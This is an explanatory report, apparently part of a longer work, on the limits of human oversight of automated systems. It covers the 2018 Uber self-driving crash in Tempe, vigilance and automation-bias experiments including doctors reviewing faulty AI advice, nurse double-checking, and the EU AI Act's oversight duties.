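Requiring a person to approve each shot limits a weapon if that person has time to decide and some information from a source other than the weapon. When either is missing, the earlier decision to allow automatic fire matters more, and commanders can attach conditions to it. In 2003 they could have required consent for every shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile, and allowed automatic fire at ballistic missiles only when a different kind of sensor had confirmed a launch. The second condition would probably have saved the F/A-18, because a false track caused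 by interference in a Patriot radar is unlikely to appear on a different kind of sensor. But it would have needed reliable data links between the sensors and the batteries, and the Defense Science Board found that the necessary links were "simply not there".

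## The test driver in Tempe: Uber's fatal crash of 2018

The operator of a self-driving test car has an easier decision than a Patriot crew, because she can see the road and braking is nearly always safe. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the operator of an Uber test car also had enough time to stop. But she was looking down, and the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

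The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. The operator could take over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating, and Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. The test was live action under an observer, on a public road with a 45 mph limit.

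### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached the place where Herzberg was crossing. It tracked its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
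|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg. System classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane. System plans to steer around it |
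| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle again, now fully in the car's path. Too late to steer around it, and a one-second pause begins |
| about 1 | 43 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Pause ends. Alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Operator starts to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The repeated reclassification did so much harm because the system discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's label. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but after each change the system treated her as a new object that was either stationary or going to travel along the lane like other traffic. The system also had no built-in allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

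Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without a crosswalk. Its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car. The company had prepared its observers for a hazard that its software could not reliably handle. Relying on observers in this way can be reasonable at an early stage, as long as they are watching.

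### The time budget with and without attention

The car was coming out of a long bend when its radar first detected Herzberg. Drivers in a bend tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB thought even an attentive operator might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away. Tests at the site showed the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), so it needed about 20 metres to stop, the distance it covered in the last 1.1 seconds before impact.

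Suppose an attentive operator takes 1.5 seconds from the moment she could see Herzberg to the moment she presses the brake:

1.5 (notice, understand, decide and act) + 1.1 (take effect) = 2.6 seconds needed, against 3.9 available

She would have stopped with 1.3 seconds to spare. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start braking. The lower figure looks cautious because it seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed.

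Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so a conscientious operator might have spent some of the spare time waiting, as a driving instructor does, to see whether the car would slow down. If she had waited longer than 1.3 seconds, the car would still have hit Herzberg, though more slowly.

The result also depends on how well a person could have seen Herzberg. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, too late for an operator who needed 2.6 seconds. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much better there than the video suggests. A police officer driving towards a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle spotted her from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and looking for her, so a real operator would have done worse, but the operator would have needed to see less than half that far.

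The operator looked up about one second before impact. The brakes alone needed 1.1 seconds, so she could not have stopped in time even if she had reacted instantly.

The test driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data show that she hadn't. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the camera inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put the phone. She did so for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at 44 mph to travel about half a kilometre.

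### Four safeguards that were missing

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had both switched off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands.

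Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's own safety system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any action by the driver, the car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. The car in the crash was travelling at about 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph maximum Volvo claimed for the system's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

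Uber's own system had weaker emergency braking. When it detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second, without sounding an alarm, to check that the danger was real and to let the operator take over. It then braked hard only if that could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. In Tempe the pause took up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was responsible for handling the emergency during the pause, but the car gave her no signal that she was.

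Uber introduced the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, which is dangerous on a busy road. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of them.

Removing only the pause would not have helped Herzberg much. Uber also limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate full braking takes

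7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. By a simple calculation, a car that began braking at once under these limits would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If Uber had also raised the second limit to 20, as it did after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

The third missing safeguard was a second person. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simple enough for the driver to do, and removed the second person. The company called this an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The operator in Tempe had begun training for the second seat and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

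The second person had mostly watched a screen, so they might not have spotted Herzberg. But they would have noticed a colleague streaming television for 40 minutes, and few people would do that with a colleague in the next seat. Removing the second person also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet herself.

The last safeguard was a camera that recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy prescribed dismissal. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed the videos of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award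 for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Even a little sampling would have helped a lot. If a supervisor had looked at ten random moments from a drive like her last one, the chance of finding her looking at the road in all ten would have been 0.66¹⁰, or about 1.6%. A single downward glance proves nothing, but three or four in ten would have been a good reason to watch the rest of the drive. Nobody knows whether her earlier drives were like her last.

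Each of Uber's technical decisions was easier to defend if the operator was paying attention. The company left the Volvo's automatic braking off and delayed braking by its own system, which made the car more dependent on her to brake. But it then made her less likely to pay attention by removing her colleague, and it seldom checked whether she did.

A long record of safe driving probably made this harder to see. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a serious failure show only that the failure rate is below about 4% per trip. Uber's fleet had covered the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if the system had driven all those miles without a serious failure, the rate could still have been one in about 190,000 miles, a distance the fleet could cover again within months.

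### Who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

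The Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight also contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The city may have made crossing there more tempting, since the wide central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. There were signs against crossing, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

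An obvious objection to this finding is that it blames a person for a predictable human limit. The same document calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If almost anyone in her seat would eventually have stopped paying attention, her lapse explains the timing of the crash but not why a lapse could kill someone. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came close to this view when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

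The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the more general problem, in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a complex automated system despite having only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator's presence similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

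In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

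But the operator had more control than Elish's term implies. She could see the road, knew how to stop the car and had enough time to do so. She had been on the road for only 39 minutes and had chosen to stream a show, which she knew was forbidden, so her attention hadn't just drifted after hours of watching an empty road. In his concurring statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, blamed complacency for her behaviour and for Uber's decision to remove the second person, since both she and Uber had seen everything go well so far.

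The operator can fairly be held responsible for using her phone, but treating her as the main cause is harder to justify if the aim is to prevent another crash. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using phones, so it had good reason to expect that some would do it again. Dismissing or retraining them one by one left the next operator alone in the same job. She could only have avoided her own lapse, but Uber could have made such lapses less likely and less dangerous.

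### Watching the operator

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again on 20 December 2018 with much narrower permission, limiting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. At that speed, an operator who sees a pedestrian 74 metres ahead has about 6 seconds to start braking, compared with 2.8 in Tempe.

The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and had worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. This took nine months, which suggests that the conflict had been solvable but inconvenient to fix. Uber's system no longer paused before braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. It also kept an object's history when it relabelled the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.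 In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it had tested this at up to 25 mph, where sudden braking is less dangerous than at 45.

Uber also put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and required a break after two hours. A new camera system tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video.

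Such a camera can interrupt a distraction, but not always soon enough. If one in the Tempe car had chimed after the operator had looked away for three seconds, she would have heard it three seconds before impact. If she took half a second to look up and another 1.5 seconds to react, she would have started braking with one second left, slightly too late to stop. The car would have hit Herzberg at about 12 mph instead of 39. A system that chimed after two seconds would have prevented the collision, but it would have sounded more often during harmless glances.

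The report to the supervisor probably helps more, since an operator who knows that someone will see every long glance away from the road is unlikely to stream a show. The camera is less useful against daydreaming, because it measures where the eyes point, and an operator can stare at a pedestrian without noticing her. The NTSB concluded that these measures only began to address the deficiencies in oversight.

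### What regulators have done since

Uber needed no permit for its tests in Arizona. Under an order the governor issued 17 days before the crash, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement about the cars' safety, but companies testing with an operator inside had to follow only the ordinary traffic laws. The state treated the operator's presence as a sufficient safeguard, without asking how Uber trained or supervised her. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

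In letters of 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked Arizona to require every company that wanted to test automated vehicles to submit an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to urge other states to do the same. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require safety assessments of developers' test programmes and to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. These assessments were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB asked Uber only to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety, which Uber expected to take until 2024.

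Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018, which officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced. It asks for a second person in the car, or extra training for a lone operator, at speeds above 25 mph. Applying for a permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing there had done so by late 2019. The state sent every application back with questions before approving it.

NHTSA refused in its reply of 6 March 2020, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to make testing safe and open (NHTSA, 2020). Lack of agreement is a reasonable objection to setting a detailed pass mark for the software, but a weaker reason not to ask whether anyone checks that operators are watching the road, a question Uber would have struggled to answer in 2018.

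Test cars drove only a tiny fraction of the country's miles, so comparing total deaths is little help in judging which cars were more dangerous. Some people still doubted that one death deserved so much attention when cars had killed almost 6,300 pedestrians in the United States in 2018, a figure reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Sumwalt's concern extended beyond Uber to the safety culture of the many other developers running similar tests.

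In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB again called for developers to make safety information about test systems available for evaluation. In later comments on automated trucks, it said an effective countermeasure to automation complacency was an "absolute necessity".

As far as the public record shows, regulators had met few of these requests by 2026. In June that year, NHTSA's own list still showed both requests addressed to it as open, but the list may be out of date, since its newest entry was from January 2024. In August, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gave no closing date for either. It recorded the request to Uber as closed on 26 April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving group. It is unclear whether Arizona ever introduced the application and expert review that the NTSB had asked for.

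## Experiments on people who watch for rare errors

The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but one crash can't show how other people would have behaved in the same seat. Psychologists have studied such questions since the 1940s by giving many people the same dull task and counting what they miss.

### Two hours in front of a clock

In the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948.

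Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements. Some people did this for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

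Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered fully. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while the National Academies chapter reports a drop of about 10% after half an hour and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. A 10% drop would not make a good observer useless. The chapter adds that in later studies the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

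On some tasks, people's performance does not decline over time. In several experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours and got little or no worse. But they missed many signals throughout, so an observer whose performance is steady may still be a poor safeguard.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. In one version of the test, he told participants to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. The warning made no difference. In another version, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Detection rose sharply after the call, although having to wait for it had made detection worse overall. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes the benefit to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive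 had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see it just as well but demand more certainty before they report it. Klein and Feltmate think a third explanation deserves more consideration, that people stop watching the display for a while. The remedy depends on the cause. People who have become too reluctant to report need a reason to speak up about doubtful signals, while those who have stopped looking probably need a rest.

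### Watching a machine that does most of the work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had a machine to rely on. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software looked after a set of gauges. They had to catch any malfunction that the software missed.

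*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design and 24 participants. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. For some participants the software always caught 14 of the 16, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. Participants had ten seconds to correct each malfunction the software missed.

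After about 20 minutes, people whose software caught the same number of malfunctions every time became substantially worse at catching the ones it missed. People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of them. Those with constant software did about equally badly whether it caught 14 malfunctions or nine, so even software that missed almost half of the malfunctions made people complacent.

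The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect of the gauges came from following instructions. But the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, because both received the same ones. The experiment is less informative about very reliable machines, because even the better software failed twice every ten minutes, while an operator of a real system may wait months for a failure.

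Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. This is good evidence for giving an observer no other duties. The instructor on flight 214 and the range safety officers at Wallops all had other work during the flight. Mackworth's participants got worse even though they had only one task, but they were watching for a skip of the pointer that was over in a moment, while a faulty gauge stayed wrong for ten seconds. The National Academies chapter reports that people miss brief signals more often than lasting ones.

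### When there is almost nothing to find

Airport screeners and radiologists examine one image after another, and nearly all of them show nothing harmful. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how the rarity of targets affects a search by changing how often the target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

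Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and in screeners at American airports. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives maximum miss rates of 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and at airports.

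Part of the effect may arise because screeners sensibly take into account how rarely they have found weapons. Suppose a screener sees a vague shape that is 50 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags contained weapons, a bag with that shape would have a 98% chance of containing one. If only one bag in 1,000 does, the chance is about 5%, so a screener who lets the bag through will usually be right. Letting it through is still the wrong decision if one missed weapon does far more harm than 20 needless searches.

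Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

### What happens when the machine improves

These experiments suggest that an observer's catch rate, d in the residual-error formula p × (1 − d), falls as the machine's error rate, p, gets smaller. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors when they are common but 30% when they are rare, and the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%:

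| In 10,000 actions | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 700 | 30 |
| Remaining | 300 | 70 |
| Residual rate, p × (1 − d) | 3% | 0.7% |

The machine has become ten times as reliable, but the number of errors that get through has fallen only to about a quarter of what it was. A smaller improvement could let more errors through than before. If the machine's error rate fell only to 5% and the reviewer's catch rate had already dropped to 30%, the rate of uncaught errors would be 3.5%.

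An authority that kept using a 70% catch rate measured at an early stage would expect 30 of the machine's 100 errors to get past the reviewer, when 70 do. If it used the same rate to estimate the machine's errors from the reviewer's 30 interventions, it would get about 43 instead of 100.

Review also takes more time for each error caught. If each action takes a minute to review, the reviewer spends about 14 minutes per error caught at first, and more than five and a half hours later. The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions one by one. Wolfe and colleagues measured a smaller fall in detection than this example assumes, from 93% to 70%.

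### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. Each nurse is supposed to work out the answer independently before they compare results. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) tested this practice on nine wards of a children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

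The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses skipped it or left it incomplete for 231. Only 36 of the completed checks, or 1%, were independent. In the other 3,296, one nurse gave their colleague information that could influence the result.

The error rate was not significantly lower when nurses did a required check than when they skipped it. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 would mean no difference, and the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study found so few independent checks that it provides almost no evidence about them. It does show that a hospital can record nearly perfect compliance even when nurses rarely do the independent check it requires.

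Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it, and these doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses asked for help when they were unsure, and a colleague who answers a real question pays more attention. Careful nurses may also ask more often, and an observational study can't separate the two explanations. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020) suggests that requiring checks for so many drugs may have made them perfunctory.

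The checks also took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of earlier studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the rules. Nurses are also less likely to follow the rules when they see little risk. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted drug errors, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

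A second nurse can help, though. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned emergency nurses to work alone or with a second nurse on a simulated patient, and planted two errors. Patient Safety Solutions reports that 9% of nurses working alone noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% of those working with a second nurse. For the other error, a wrong vial, the detection rates were 54% and 100%. By the residual-error formula, the second nurse caught about 26% of the dosage errors that a nurse alone would have missed, and all of the wrong vials.

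In this experiment, nurses working in pairs always consulted their colleague when confused, while those working alone often dismissed their doubts. But some second nurses, usually older and more experienced, talked the first nurse out of a correct suspicion. Nurses may also be more alert in a simulation than on an ordinary shift, so the benefit of a second nurse is probably smaller in practice.

### Doctors with faulty AI advice

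A reviewer of AI advice may look carefully and still accept a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias is older than today's AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation.

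*Augmentation or erosion?* treats a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
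|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was fictitious and hospitals would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong about 12 of 40 mammograms. A better product would make fewer errors, but Wolfe's result suggests that readers might then catch a smaller share of them.

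Newer experiments have used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

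Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty set had errors in only three of the six cases, so if those errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Every doctor had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

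Other professionals show a similar pattern. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct and in 40% when it was wrong. They also felt more confident with the AI, whether or not it was right, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which human judgement was especially necessary. Showing people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance, and they adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

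Doctors using a good machine can also do worse than the machine alone if they reject its correct answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. The cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented statements, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They caught most of the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists did the counting, the 6.5% may leave out hallucinations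 that nobody noticed.

The kind of error may explain why these doctors did better. One of AMIE's hallucinations was a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't mention, which a cardiologist can catch by reading the report. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is harder to catch because no single document contradicts it. As John McDermid argued, an observer needs a source of knowledge other than the system, and the cardiologists had the scan report.

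### Training, warnings and cues

Some evidence suggests that expertise protects people from automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, residents at the higher level of training had about 90% lower odds of this bias. But only 20 residents took part, so the true effect could be much smaller. Years of training in the task itself also differ from a 20-hour course on AI.

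Warning people about AI errors takes little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with advice from an AI. Some were told beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some were told nothing about its accuracy. As the title indicates, warning people of errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. The students had little knowledge of the invented disease to set against the AI's advice, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

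A more specific warning worked with doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other gave each recommendation a number and a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors.

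The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. It isn't clear how much each cue contributed. The traffic light probably directed the doctors' attention to the right cases, which a general warning can't do. But it requires running three more models for every recommendation, and if they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light will make a doctor more likely to accept that mistake.

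### Other countermeasures and their costs

Shortening the watch is the remedy with the longest record. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, but alternating half an hour of work with half an hour of rest takes two people for every post, unless they can do other useful work in between. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance and took up roughly a tenth of the working time. After the Tempe crash, Uber required a break after two hours, which is four times as long as Mackworth's participants took to get worse. Driving is more varied than watching a clock, though, so the right interval may be longer.

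Planted test errors measure the catch rate and make targets less rare. At many airports, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. Laboratory results only partly support this approach. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also increased false alarms.

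Planting errors in bursts matters because spreading them thinly may achieve little. If one item in 1,000 contains a real error, planting about 110 more items with errors per 1,000 raises the share to 10% and the reviewer's workload by 11%. But untrained people can still miss more than 40% of targets at that rate. Raising the share to half would double the workload, so it makes sense only for short periods. Beginning training with frequent errors may also help, since several studies in the National Academies chapter found that people trained this way still did better once signals became rare.

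In live work, someone must also ensure that a planted error never takes effect. A planted X-ray image is harmless, but a planted overdose must not reach the patient even if the reviewer approves it.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means deliberately adding friction to a decision. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. The larger drawback is time, because a reviewer who judges each case from scratch does the whole job again. An organisation could limit this to a random sample or to the most dangerous cases.

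Attention monitoring is harder to assess. Gaze cameras like Uber's can't detect daydreaming, a serious gap if it causes most misses of rare targets. Response times may be a better measure. In the experiment with 30-second pauses, participants also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. They were best at detecting the real signals and avoiding false reports when they responded quickly to the light. An employer could use occasional flashes to find out when someone needs a break. But the flashes add a second task, and in Mackworth's experiment even waiting for a telephone call made people perform worse.

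### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human observers for high-risk AI systems. Article 14, described in the first section, applies to the providers of these systems. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people in the work.

Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, outside the supervised test environments that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. Suitably qualified people with the necessary capacity, training and authority must oversee each test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and may be extended by up to six more.

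Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 60 is in a separate chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

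Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2021 paper. He argues that such policies can do harm because people mostly can't do what they require, and the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

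Sterz and colleagues would reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. The cardiology trial and the simulation with planted drug errors support this, since people in both caught errors that would otherwise have remained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interface design second. On that view, a bad result may be a reason to change the reviewer's workload, authority or information rather than to give up on review. Without a reviewer, even the 30% of errors caught in the example above would be missed.

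These replies show that oversight can work, but not that it works in a particular office. Green's objection is strongest where the law accepts credentials as evidence. The doctors in Pakistan had completed a course on evaluating AI output and would probably have looked competent to an inspector under Article 26. Agreement rates, such as those from Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, don't establish whether oversight works either.

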